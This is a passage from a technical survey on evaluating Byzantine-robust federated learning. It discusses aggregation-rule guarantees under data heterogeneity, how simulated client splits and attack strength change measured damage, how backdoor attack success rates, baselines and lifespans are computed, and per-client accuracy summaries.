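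Recent theory, such as *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), still uses the limit $1/(2+B^2)$. This limit is a worst case over all problems with a given $B$, so a particular task may tolerate more malicious clients. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) studies how differences between clients' gradients change during training and gives a convergence bound for regression when fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

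### What longer training can remove

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, divide the error of a defended training run into two parts. The optimization error shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The Byzantine error stays however long training lasts. They measure error by the length of the gradient of $\bar F$, and on that scale the Byzantine error is at least of order

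$$\sqrt{\rho\,\delta}\;\zeta.$$

The symbol $\rho$ describes the quality of the aggregation rule. The squared distance between the rule's output and the true mean of the honest updates must be at most $\rho\delta$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that mean. With 20% malicious clients, the best possible value of $\rho\delta$ is 1/3, while the proven values are about 2.7 for the trimmed mean and 8 for Krum. Krum's bound on the distance itself is therefore about five times that of an ideal rule. These guarantees cover the worst case and do not predict accuracy.

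*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives an example with two honest clients whose losses differ in slope and curvature, but the differences cancel in the average. In this example, an aggregation rule can satisfy the usual definition of robustness and still lead training to the minimum of a different function.

Shi and colleagues also prove the minimum number of gradient computations a method needs to make the optimization error small, and they give methods that nearly match it. Some of these computations are needed because of random noise in the honest gradients, since each client computes its gradient on a sample of its data. With the plain mean and no attackers, the noise averages out as more clients join. With a defence, part of the computation needed depends on $\rho\delta$ and does not fall as more clients join, so some of the benefit of cooperation is lost. A defence may also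 need more rounds, so an experiment that stops every method after the same number of rounds can make a slow method look fragile.

### The guarantees cover an average

All of these theorems concern $\bar F$, the average loss of the honest clients. Allouah and colleagues explicitly define the goal of robust learning as minimizing this average, which weights every honest client equally. The average can be small even when some honest clients have a large loss.

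Suppose a defence guarantees an average loss of at most 0.2 over 20 honest clients, and losses cannot be negative. The losses then add up to at most 4, so one client could have a loss of 4 while the others have 0. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, as is usual for classification, a loss of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Guessing evenly among ten classes would give a loss of only 2.3. In a less extreme case, 19 clients could have a loss of 0.1 and the last a loss of 2.1, which is hardly better than guessing. The guarantee for any one client becomes weaker as the federation grows. With 1,000 honest clients, the same average allows one of them a loss of 200.

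In the ten-client example, suppose that the tenth client is honest and the server ends training at $w=0$ instead of the optimum, $w=1$. The average loss rises by only 0.5, but the tenth client's own loss rises from 40.5 to 50, while the other nine have slightly lower losses than at the optimum. This outcome still meets the guarantee of a theorem that allows an excess average loss of 0.5.

The assumptions about heterogeneity don't ensure that the model works for every client, because $\zeta^2$, $G^2$ and $B^2$ also bound averages over the honest clients and allow one of them to be very different from the rest. A proof that a method is robust in this sense is good evidence about the federation as a whole, but an evaluation has to measure separately whether every hospital gets a usable model.

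### Separating the damage of an attack from other losses

If a defended model scores 70% under attack on heterogeneous data, the attack need not be the main reason. The data may be hard to learn from when they are spread unevenly. The defence may discard useful updates even when nobody attacks. Only what remains is damage from the attack, and one can separate the three by changing one condition at a time. The accuracies in this example are invented:

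| Split | Aggregation rule | Clients | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | Mean | All honest | 92% | |
| Heterogeneous | Mean | All honest | 87% | −5 points: heterogeneity |
| Heterogeneous | Defence | All honest | 79% | −8 points: cost of the defence |
| Heterogeneous | Defence | Future attackers left out | 77% | −2 points: missing honest data |
| Heterogeneous | Defence | Attackers present | 70% | −7 points: the attack |

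The attack caused only 7 of the 22 points lost between the first and last rows, so comparing those two rows alone would overstate its effect. The rows are comparable only if every run uses the same model, test data and tuning effort, and if the heterogeneous runs use the same division of the data among clients.

The fourth row is there because simulated attackers usually replace honest clients. Those clients' data help train the model only in the run without an attack, so the attacked run would lose some accuracy even if the attackers sent nothing. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) uses leave-out runs to separate this loss from the damage done by the attack in federations of a few hospitals, where a single missing client can remove a large part of the data. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the issue by dividing all the training data among the honest clients.

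One more run is needed to measure the benefit of the defence, using the undefended mean under attack. If that run scores 45%, the defence raises accuracy by 25 points when there is an attack and lowers it by 8 when there is none. Expected accuracy is then higher with the defence if the chance of an attack is above 8/33, or about 24%. An operator who cannot tolerate a model at 45% may want the defence even when an attack is much less likely.

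A defence can substantially reduce performance in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST with no malicious clients. They made the classes unequal, with each about half as common as the one before, and compared an i.i.d. split with one that sorted the images by class. They tested the mean, Krum and three other aggregation rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping shortens updates that are far from a reference point and then averages all the updates.

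| Rule, with no attack | i.i.d. split | Split by class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Heterogeneity lowered performance by less than 0.1 points with mean aggregation, and Krum lowered it by 0.8 points on i.i.d. data. Heterogeneity and Krum together lowered it by 8.9 points. The loss a defence causes on i.i.d. data is therefore a poor guide to the loss it causes on heterogeneous data, and the run without an attack has to use the same data split as the attacked run.

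When clients' data differ, there may be no typical client to select. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which clients alternately hold the values +1 and −1. The true mean is about 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1.

The accuracies also understate the loss. The test set had the same class imbalance, so a model that recognized only the three most common digits would score about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the weak rules had in effect learned only the top two or three classes. Their remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying the rule. With groups of two, Krum rose to 93.3% and the geometric median to 97.3%, but the malicious share of the rule's inputs can double because one malicious update spoils its whole group's average.

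*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports results for one defence with and without attacks at several levels of heterogeneity, so readers can easily calculate the damage from each attack. In label flipping, malicious clients train on wrong labels. In sign flipping, they reverse their updates, and in inner product manipulation (IPM), they send a scaled-down reversal of the honest average. Smaller values of the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ make the clients' data more heterogeneous.

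| | i.i.d. | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 91.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 84.2% |
| Points lost to label flipping | 4.8 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Points lost to sign flipping | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Points lost to IPM | 8.3 | 7.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

At $\alpha=0.2$, accuracy under IPM was 66.9%, 24.1 points below the i.i.d. run without an attack. The attack accounts for 17.3 of those points. The other 6.8 reflect both the difficulty of the skewed data and any extra accuracy the defence loses on it, which can't be separated because every run used the defence. Mild skew did not increase the damage from any attack, but stronger skew roughly doubled the damage from label flipping and IPM.

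The paper summarizes its results as a loss of at most 19% relative to i.i.d. data. That figure compares IPM on skewed data with IPM on i.i.d. data, so it measures the effect of heterogeneity under attack and excludes the damage IPM already does on i.i.d. data. The attackers controlled 60% or 70% of the clients, which is above the one-half limit for any general guarantee based on updates alone. The limit does not rule out good results against particular attacks or from a server with additional information.

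### The simulated split is part of the result

The way an experiment divides a standard dataset among artificial clients can change how robust a defence appears. One common method sorts the clients into as many groups as there are classes. It assigns each image of class $l$ to group $l$ with probability $q$, and otherwise to one of the other groups at random. It then spreads each group's images evenly over its clients. With ten classes, $q=0.1$ gives i.i.d. data, while at $q=0.9$ about 90% of each client's images belong to a single class. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests a new defence this way, with 200 clients and $q$ at 0.6 and 0.9.

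Clients in the same group have the same mix of classes, however strong the skew. With 200 clients in ten equal groups, each honest client shares its data distribution with 19 others. In a Dirichlet split, by contrast, each client has its own mix.

Khan and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on Fashion-MNIST, using the trimmed mean and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious in the attacked runs. They used the attack from their class-imbalance experiment. Each cell gives the results at the weakest and strongest skew they tried.

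| | Grouped split ($q$ from 0.1 to 0.9) | Dirichlet split ($\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 89% to 84% | 88% to 86% |
| Accuracy under attack | 84% to 75% | 80% to 59% |
| Damage of the attack | 5 to 9 points | 8 to 27 points |

At the strongest skew, the same attack on the same defence and dataset did three times as much damage with the Dirichlet split as with the grouped one. Without an attack, accuracy fell by only 2 points across the Dirichlet settings, compared with 5 across the grouped ones, so heterogeneity that hardly disturbs ordinary training can still greatly help an attacker. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates are more spread out under the Dirichlet split, which makes a malicious update harder to distinguish from them. Their earlier study found the same advantage for the grouped split on CIFAR-10.

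The comparison doesn't prove that grouping alone makes the difference. The weakest grouped setting is i.i.d., while the weakest Dirichlet setting is already skewed, and $q=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$ may not be equally strong. The splits also differ in how evenly they distribute data. When Khan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, the grouped split gave nearly all of them about 500 images, while the Dirichlet split gave them widely varying amounts. The kind of split mattered much less for FedRecover, the method that repairs a poisoned model. Its shortfall was 7 and 12.6 points at two grouped settings and 8.2 and 13.3 points at two Dirichlet settings.

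Khan and colleagues recommend the Dirichlet split because its clients, like real ones, vary in how much data they have and which classes they hold. This variation makes it the harder of the two splits and probably the more realistic, though Yuan and colleagues found that it lacks real users' personal differences in handwriting or style. It is safest to test a defence on data divided among its real owners and on more than one simulated split, and to publish exactly how each split was made. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for such experiments, makes the split easier to report by recording it in the same configuration file as the attack, the aggregation rule and the number of clients.

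The measured damage also depends on the attack's strength. About 40% of the 50 defence papers in Khan and colleagues' survey used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. Even stronger attacks can be too weak for heterogeneous data. In 2025, *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* re-examined two well-known attacks from research on i.i.d. data, IPM and A Little Is Enough. Earlier tests had not adjusted them to the wider spread of honest updates on heterogeneous data. Once adjusted, they became much more effective and often did more harm than attacks designed for heterogeneous clients. The points lost in a published experiment are therefore a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do, and in older experiments on heterogeneous data that limit may be far too low.

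## What the attack success rate measures when clients differ

Most of the attacks discussed so far were untargeted, so accuracy was enough to measure their damage. Measuring a backdoor's damage also requires the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. The formula given earlier applies to one model and one test set at one moment in training. It hardly matters whose inputs carry the trigger if clients' data are alike, but if the data differ, two researchers can run the same attack and correctly report very different ASRs.

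### The choices behind one number

An ASR depends on at least five choices:

- Whose inputs carry the trigger. Researchers usually add it to a common test set. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) does this and then averages the result over all participants, so the score cannot reflect differences between the participants' own inputs.
- Whether inputs that already belong to the target class count. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) counts them, while *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) leaves them out.
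- Which model the researcher tests, the shared one or one that a client has adapted to its own data.
- Which rounds count. *DOPA* (2025) averages rounds 51 to 60, *FedBAP* (2025) gives both the average and the highest value of the last 20 rounds, and *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* averages the last 100.
- Which clients enter the average, and with what weights. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) has only four clients, one of them malicious, and reports that client's ASR separately from the honest clients' mean. In a single average, the attacker's own client would have a quarter of the weight.

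The first choice matters even when everyone uses the same model, because a trigger may work better on some classes than on others. Let $r_c$ be the share of triggered inputs of class $c$ that receive the attacker's label $t$, and let $q_{k,c}$ be the share of class $c$ among client $k$'s inputs outside the target class. If the clients' images of each class are alike, the client's expected ASR is

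$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\sum_{c\neq t}q_{k,c}\,r_c.$$

Suppose the attacker's target label is "bird" in CIFAR-10, and the trigger works on 90% of vehicles but only 30% of animals. Four of the other nine classes are vehicles and five are animals, so a balanced test set gives an ASR of about 57%. A client with only vehicles has an ASR of 90%, and one with only cats and dogs has an ASR of 30%.

The trigger used for testing can also differ from the one the attackers trained on. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and researchers normally test the model on the full trigger. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found that models attacked this way also respond to single pieces. The best single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. They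 checked 15 papers that evaluate this attack, and none had tested the pieces separately.

### Inputs that already belong to the target class

Counting inputs from the target class causes a problem that label skew makes much worse. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of client $k$'s test inputs whose correct answer is $t$, and suppose that the model still recognizes them with the trigger added. The ASR over all inputs is then

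$$\mathrm{ASR}^{\text{all}}_k=\pi_k+(1-\pi_k)\,\mathrm{ASR}_k,$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_k$ counts only the other inputs. For a perfect model that ignores the trigger, this equals $\pi_k$: the 10% of the earlier example if the client has ten equally common classes, but 70% if 70% of its examples are in the target class.

An average over clients may not show this. If equally large clients divide a balanced ten-class dataset among themselves, their values of $\pi_k$ average 10%, however unevenly they hold the target class. At every level of skew, the client-mean ASR is therefore 10% for the perfect model and 82% for a model whose backdoor works on 80% of each client's inputs from other classes.

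The clients' ranking is another matter. In this invented example, an unattacked model would make no mistakes at any of the four clients:

| Client | Share of target class | ASR, other inputs only | ASR, all inputs | Rise above the unattacked model, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60 points |
| B | 10% | 60% | 64% | 54 points |
| C | 70% | 20% | 76% | 6 points |
| D | 70% | 100% | 100% | 30 points |

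The trigger works three times as often on A's inputs as on C's inputs from outside the target class, but C has the higher ASR when all inputs are counted. Subtracting the unattacked model's ASR correctly ranks C lowest, but it makes D look only half as exposed as A, even though the trigger never fails at D. This happens because 70% of D's inputs already had the attacker's label. Excluding target-class inputs puts the clients in the right order.

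Counting target-class inputs also affects whether a defence passes a fixed threshold. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) call a defence successful if it brings the backdoor's success rate below 20% and lowers ordinary accuracy by no more than 3%. They measure the success rate over the triggered samples and don't mention excluding target-class inputs. If those inputs do count, a defence tested on a balanced ten-class test set must keep the success rate on the other inputs below about 11%. On client C's data, even a perfect model would fail to meet the 20% limit.

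Excluding the target class can leave a skewed client with few test inputs. A client with 20 test examples, 14 of them from the target class, has six left. Each one changes its ASR by about 17 points, and at a true ASR of 50% the standard error is about 20 points. A client with only target-class examples has no ASR, since the formula divides zero by zero. Recording it as 0% would lower the average and make the defence look better than it is. It is more accurate to list such a client separately, with its number of usable inputs. A researcher can also test the client's model on other clients' inputs, but that measures the risk if the client's data changed, not its present risk.

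### The baseline trigger rate

Even after this exclusion, some triggered inputs receive the attacker's label for reasons unrelated to the malicious clients. A model makes ordinary mistakes, and a trigger may happen to resemble the target class. The baseline trigger rate $b_k$ is the share of client $k$'s triggered inputs, outside the target class, that receive label $t$ from a model that nobody attacked. The part due to the attack is

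$$\mathrm{ASR}_k-b_k.$$

The unattacked model should come from the same split, aggregation rule and round as the attacked one. For clients A to D, $b_k$ is zero, so this difference equals the ASR on other inputs and keeps the correct order.

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, calculate such a rate, which they call the background rate, for a classifier of simple drawings trained with ten clients. They measure ASR on the 4,500 test images outside the target class. With 30% of the clients malicious, the backdoor had an ASR of 21.9% under federated averaging. A defence that compares each update with one computed on the server's own clean data reduced it to 1.8%. When ASR is this low, it must be compared with the background rate to tell whether any of the backdoor remains.

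The baseline can also be very high. Dao and colleagues tested an attack that uses the current shared model to design a trigger resembling features of the target class. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was as high as 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything, and 100% by the end of the attack. Poisoning may therefore have added only 40 points. The other 60 come from a weakness in the trained model itself, which is still a danger to anyone who uses it. A defence that rejected every malicious update could still have an ASR of 60% and be wrongly judged a failure.

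When each client uses a model adapted to its own data, baselines can differ from client to client. Ye and colleagues note that an honest model trained on skewed labels tends to predict its most common label, and so closely resembles a model with a backdoor. Suppose that C's adapted model gives the target label to 15% of C's other inputs without any attack. Then only 5 of C's 20 percentage points come from the backdoor, which a single baseline for the whole federation would not show.

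### A study of individual clients

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) examines how many honest clients a backdoor affects, which ones, and why. In the paper's attack, the malicious clients all pull the shared model towards the same backdoored model, while the honest clients' updates point in different directions and partly cancel out.

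Lai and colleagues tested federated averaging and two methods that give each client a personalized model. They used two datasets: FEMNIST, with 3,400 clients, and Sentiment, with 5,600 clients and over a million tweets. They divided both by Dirichlet splits with $\alpha$ from 0.01 (extreme skew) to 100 (close to i.i.d.). Each client set aside 15% of its data for testing. The attacker controlled 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the clients and wanted the model to predict class 0.

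The average ASR hardly depended on skew, at 83.3% for $\alpha=0.01$, 80.0% for $\alpha=1$ and 79.9% for $\alpha=100$. The ASR varied far more between individual clients. Lai and colleagues ranked the honest FEMNIST clients by how strongly the attack appeared to affect them and compared four groups. They plotted these groups for a run in which the server clipped updates and added noise as a defense.

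| Honest clients | ASR | Similarity to the attacker's data | ASR if clients differed only by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.5% | 0.95 | 70% |
| Next 24% | 67.1% | 0.91 | 58% |
| Next 25% | 58.2% | 0.90 | 50% |
| Bottom half | 31.6% | 0.85 | 41% |

The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last is a rough calculation explained below. Their best-known result is that 0.5% of clients could give the backdoor a success rate above 70% on 15% of the honest clients, even with robust training methods. (They put 0.5% at 28 clients in Sentiment and 7 in FEMNIST, although 0.5% of 3,400 is 17.)

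These numbers support the warning that an average can hide badly affected clients. But two features of the measure can exaggerate the differences.

The printed formula for ASR averages over all of a client's test inputs, including those already in the target class, class 0. The score that ranks the clients is the sum of this ASR and the client's ordinary accuracy. A perfect, unattacked model has an accuracy of 1 and an ASR of $\pi_k$, the share of class 0 in the client's test inputs, so its score is $1+\pi_k$. The clients with the most class 0 would therefore rank as the "most affected" even without an attack.

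How much this matters depends on the number of classes. Dao and colleagues use the tweet collection Sentiment140 with two labels, positive and negative. If Lai and colleagues' version also has two equally common labels, a perfect model would have an average ASR of 50% by their formula. At $\alpha=1$, the share of target-class tweets would be spread evenly between 0 and 100% across clients, so even without an attacker, 30% of clients would have an ASR above 70%, twice the 15% in their headline result.

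This error affects FEMNIST much less because the dataset has 62 classes. Even at $\alpha=0.01$, fewer than 1% of clients would have more than 70% of their examples in class 0. High ASRs at 15% of clients therefore can't be due to the formula alone, though a few unharmed clients could appear in the top 1% because of it. In one defended FEMNIST experiment with 0.1% malicious clients, the most affected quarter of clients had an average ASR of only 4.55%, which also suggests that the formula adds little to the ASR there.

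The other problem is that Lai and colleagues used the same test results to select the most affected clients and to report how affected they were, so some clients rank at the top partly by luck. FEMNIST has about 237 images per client, which leaves about 36 for testing. The average ASR across the four groups, weighted by size, is about 47%. If every client had a true ASR of 47%, each client's measured ASR would have a standard error of about 8 points, and ranking clients by measured ASR would produce the last column of the table.

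Chance alone could therefore produce a gap of almost 30 points between the top 1% and the bottom half. The reported gap is 67 points, so there are probably real differences between clients. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that clients have equally large test sets and are ranked by ASR alone. ASR would vary more by chance for clients with fewer test images, and including accuracy in the ranking would weaken the selection effect on ASR.

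Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a baseline from an unattacked model or corrects for the selection. A simple way to do both is to leave out the target class, rank clients on half of their remaining test inputs, and report the ASR on the other half next to the baseline trigger rate.

These problems matter less for comparisons between attacks. On Sentiment, the new attack's ASR was about 26% above the best competing attack's. Target-class inputs raise the ASR of both attacks on the same data, so they cannot cause this gap. The results are good evidence that the attack is strong, but weaker evidence about how many clients it harms and how much.

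Lai and colleagues explain the differences between clients by how similar each client's data is to the attacker's, but their measure of similarity is questionable. They add up each client's label counts class by class and compare the running totals with the attacker's by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions. The running totals depend on the order of the classes, which is arbitrary. Suppose the attacker has equally many examples of all 62 classes. Clients that each have only one class are equally unbalanced, but their similarity to the attacker is 0.87 if that class is the first, 0.94 if it is the 21st, and 0.22 if it is the last.

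The same calculation suggests that clients with only class 0 do not make up most of the top 1%, whose average similarity was 0.95. They could make up most of it only if the attacker's data also contained unusually many examples of the first few classes.

### Skew can help or hinder a backdoor

The small rise in average ASR from 79.9% to 83.3% does not show that heterogeneity generally helps attackers. With MetaFed, one of Lai and colleagues' personalized methods, the ASR rose slightly as the data became less skewed. *CACTUS* (2026) found a much larger effect in the same direction for a speech-recognition task in decentralized learning, where there is no central server. Going from i.i.d. data to a Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.1$ lowered the ASR on honest participants from 51.2% to 11.3% and ordinary accuracy from 96.3% to 64.7%, so the model learned both the task and the backdoor less well.

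Skew can have the opposite effect when a server tries to detect malicious updates. Ye and colleagues tested nine such defences. One of them, FLAME, groups similar updates and removes the rest. It stopped the backdoor in most settings, but the ASR was still 91.9% at $\alpha=0.1$. Another, FoolsGold, looks for suspiciously similar updates. It worked well when clients differed in amount of data or level of image noise, but the ASR stayed above 92% under label skew. The malicious clients' labels differed too, so their updates no longer resembled one another.

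A low attack success rate on skewed data may mean that the defence worked or that the model learned little overall. Ordinary accuracy and a run without the defence on the same data split help to tell these cases apart.

### Rare inputs and small groups of users

A backdoor doesn't need an artificial mark. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, studied edge-case backdoors, which change the model's answer on rare but natural inputs. Formally, if $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs, an edge-case set contains only inputs with $P_X(x)\le p$ for some small positive $p$. In separate experiments, the attacker wanted the model to classify photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and a "7" in old Swedish church handwriting as a "1".

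Here the ASR is the share of these special inputs that the model gives the attacker's label, so it doesn't depend on how many people have such inputs or how often they occur. Suppose 1,000 clients hold equal amounts of data, and 10 of them write some characters in an unusual style. These characters make up 30% of those 10 clients' data. A backdoor makes the model misclassify 95% of these characters, all of which it would otherwise have classified correctly.

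| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ASR on the unusual characters | 95% |
| Clients with any such characters | 1% |
| Loss of accuracy at each of those clients | 28.5 points |
| Loss of client-mean accuracy | 0.285 points |

The high ASR concerns only ten clients, but the harm to them is serious, and the tiny fall in mean accuracy does not reflect it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues do not expect such failures to be frequent or to affect many users, but warn that they can disproportionately affect small groups, such as people whose handwriting is uncommon in the training data.

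The average ASR of an artificial trigger can also hide harm concentrated at a few clients. If the trigger always works at 20 of 1,000 clients and works on 1% of inputs at the others, the client-mean ASR is about 3%. A report that a defence "reduced the ASR to 3%" would be correct but useless to those 20 clients. The ASR is measured only on inputs that contain the trigger. Someone has to add an artificial mark to a client's inputs, whereas a person with an unusual "7" supplies the trigger every time they write one.

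When the trigger is natural, such as an unusual "7", an unattacked model may already misclassify it as a "1". The baseline should therefore be the unattacked model's error rate on the same rare inputs, because its error rate on ordinary digits would be far too low.

The risk also depends on other clients' data. Wang and colleagues varied how many of the rare examples belonged to honest clients, who labelled them correctly. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of these examples, although it was still fairly strong when they held half. They believe honest training erases the backdoor. A group with rare inputs is therefore most exposed when hardly anyone else has similar data, or when a defence such as Krum rejects the honest clients who do.

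### How long a backdoor lasts

The ASR in the last round of an attack does not show whether the backdoor will disappear once the malicious clients stop. BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, uses three measures: the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack ($\mathrm{ASR}_{30}$), the highest ASR in any round, and the lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack for which the ASR stays above 50%.

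The next table gives their results for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. The attacker controlled 10% of 100 clients for 300 rounds, and training then continued for another 300 without attacks. The last rule, robust learning rate, reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction.

| Aggregation rule | $\mathrm{ASR}_{30}$ | Highest ASR | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 rounds |
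| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 rounds |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 rounds |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 rounds |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100% | 97 rounds |

The mean and the median have almost the same $\mathrm{ASR}_{30}$, but the backdoor lasted over 40 times as long with the mean. Robust learning rate looks good on average, but in at least one round the trigger worked on every input. A company that released the model from such a round would distribute a fully working backdoor.

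Ye and colleagues note that a backdoor's success may fluctuate during training. A single round is therefore a poor basis for comparing defences. The server's learning rate sets how far each round moves the shared model. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate slows both the learning of the backdoor and its later disappearance, so how long backdoors last can be compared only between experiments that use the same rate.

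Lifespan also depends heavily on its threshold. With mean aggregation, an edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10 had an $\mathrm{ASR}_{30}$ of 46.6% and a peak of 50.5%, but a lifespan of zero. A backdoor that stayed at 49% for 300 rounds would also have a lifespan of zero. A backdoor that always worked at 40% of equally large clients and never at the others would have the same lifespan, because its average success rate is 40%. Calculating the lifespan for each client would reveal the difference.

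Lian and colleagues call success during the attack "exposure" and use "persistence" only for success after the last malicious update. Of the 19 studies of distributed attacks they reviewed, 12 reported no attack-free period. Their own experiments illustrate why such a period is necessary. In one setting, either one or four attackers inserted a backdoor into a CIFAR-10 model, and the ASR right after the last insertion was always between 90% and 98%. After 100 rounds without attacks, the ASR was 22.8 percentage points higher for four attackers with the full trigger than for one attacker who had inserted the backdoor once.

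Lai and colleagues report that their backdoor lost only 1% of its success after 40 rounds, compared with 40% for an older attack. According to Lian and colleagues, however, the study reports no period without attacks. The result may therefore show only that the backdoor is stable while the malicious clients remain active, not that it survives without them.

Dao and colleagues' lifespan figures only partly support their claim that edge-case backdoors generally persist longer than fixed triggers, though they note that this depends on the dataset. Edge-case backdoors might be expected to last longest because they use rare inputs, and few honest clients have the examples that would correct them. On FEMNIST with mean aggregation, the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds and the fixed trigger 48. But across eight aggregation rules and two datasets, the edge-case backdoor lasted longer in six comparisons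 and the fixed trigger in eight, with two ties at zero.

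## Measuring accuracy client by client

Average accuracy across clients can stay high while the model does badly on a few of them, as happened with one of the two defences in the earlier example. Testing the model on each honest client's own data reveals these failures. A researcher can list all the accuracies for ten hospitals but needs to summarise them for thousands of phones. The usual summaries often rank two models differently, and small test sets distort most of them.

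### The measures

As before, $A_k$ is the model's accuracy on the test data of honest client $k$, and there are $K$ honest clients. If $\bar A$ is their client-mean accuracy, the standard deviation and worst-client accuracy are

$$s=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(A_k-\bar A)^2},\qquad A_{\min}=\min_k A_k.$$

A low percentile, the ratio of lowest to highest accuracy, and the share of clients that reach a threshold $\tau$ are

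$$Q_p=\min\{a:\ \#\{k:A_k\le a\}\ge pK\},\qquad R=\frac{\min_k A_k}{\max_k A_k},\qquad S_\tau=\frac{\#\{k:A_k\ge\tau\}}{K}.$$

With $p=0.1$ and 100 clients, $Q_p$ is the tenth-lowest accuracy. The threshold $\tau$ has to come from outside the data, for example the lowest accuracy at which a hospital would still use the model. A similar measure to the percentile is the mean accuracy of the lowest tenth of clients. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021) reports both percentiles and tail means of the clients' errors, and *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* averages the lowest quarter of accuracies.

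*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) measures robustness to an attack by the mean accuracy across honest clients, and fairness by the standard deviation across the same clients. (Its formal definition of fairness uses the spread of test losses, but its experiments use accuracy.) The ratio comes from Wang and colleagues, who introduced edge-case backdoors. It is 1 if every client has the same accuracy and 0 if the model gets everything wrong at some client. Because heterogeneity alone can lower the ratio, they measured it on i.i.d. data, except for some unusual extra images that they gave to one honest client.

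### Hard cases

Suppose that ten of 100 honest clients have an accuracy of 70%, eighty have 80% and ten have 90%. For now, these figures are exact. The table gives the measures for this starting point and after five separate changes:

- Equally bad: every client falls to 40%.
- Most gain: the ten weakest clients stay at 70%, and everyone else gains 8 points.
- Wrong labels: one client with 80% has corrupted test labels, so its measured accuracy is 5%.
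- Attack: five clients fall from 80% to 10%.
- Levelling down: every client falls to 70%, the level of the weakest.

| Measure | Start | Equally bad | Most gain | Wrong labels | Attack | Levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80% | 40% | 87.2% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 70% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 4.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Worst client | 70% | 40% | 70% | 5% | 10% | 70% |
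| 10th percentile | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean of lowest tenth | 70% | 40% | 70% | 63.5% | 40% | 70% |
| Lowest/highest | 0.78 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Share with at least 65% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 100% |

The standard deviation and the ratio reach their best possible values when all clients are equally bad, and also after levelling down, which helps nobody. They get worse when 90 clients gain and nobody loses. Both can therefore improve because the best-off clients do worse. The worst client's accuracy, the percentile, the lowest tenth and the share above the threshold don't have this fault, but they don't change after levelling down, and only the mean gets worse.

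The attack lowers the mean by only 3.5 points and leaves the 10th percentile unchanged, because a percentile doesn't depend on how low the values below it are. Even the 5th percentile is unreliable here, because it varies with the method of calculation. The formula above gives 10%, but the default method in NumPy, a widely used software library, interpolates between the fifth- and sixth-lowest values and gives 67%. The mean for the lowest tenth of clients does reflect the attack, dropping from 70% to 40%.

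Worst-client accuracy can make one client's mislabelled test set look worse than an attack that harms five clients. Accuracy alone can't distinguish wrong labels from a bad model, so evaluators have to check the client's labels before blaming the defence. The share of clients above an accuracy threshold at least shows how many clients have low accuracy.

Every change in the table affects at least one of the mean, the lowest tenth and the share above a threshold, and none of these measures improves when clients only lose accuracy. A higher mean doesn't imply higher accuracy for the weakest clients. On a small cancer dataset, the method in *CovFedAvg* (2026) raised client-mean accuracy from 95.34% to 95.81%, while worst-client accuracy, averaged over runs, fell from 92.59% to 91.67%.

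### Is low spread the same as fairness?

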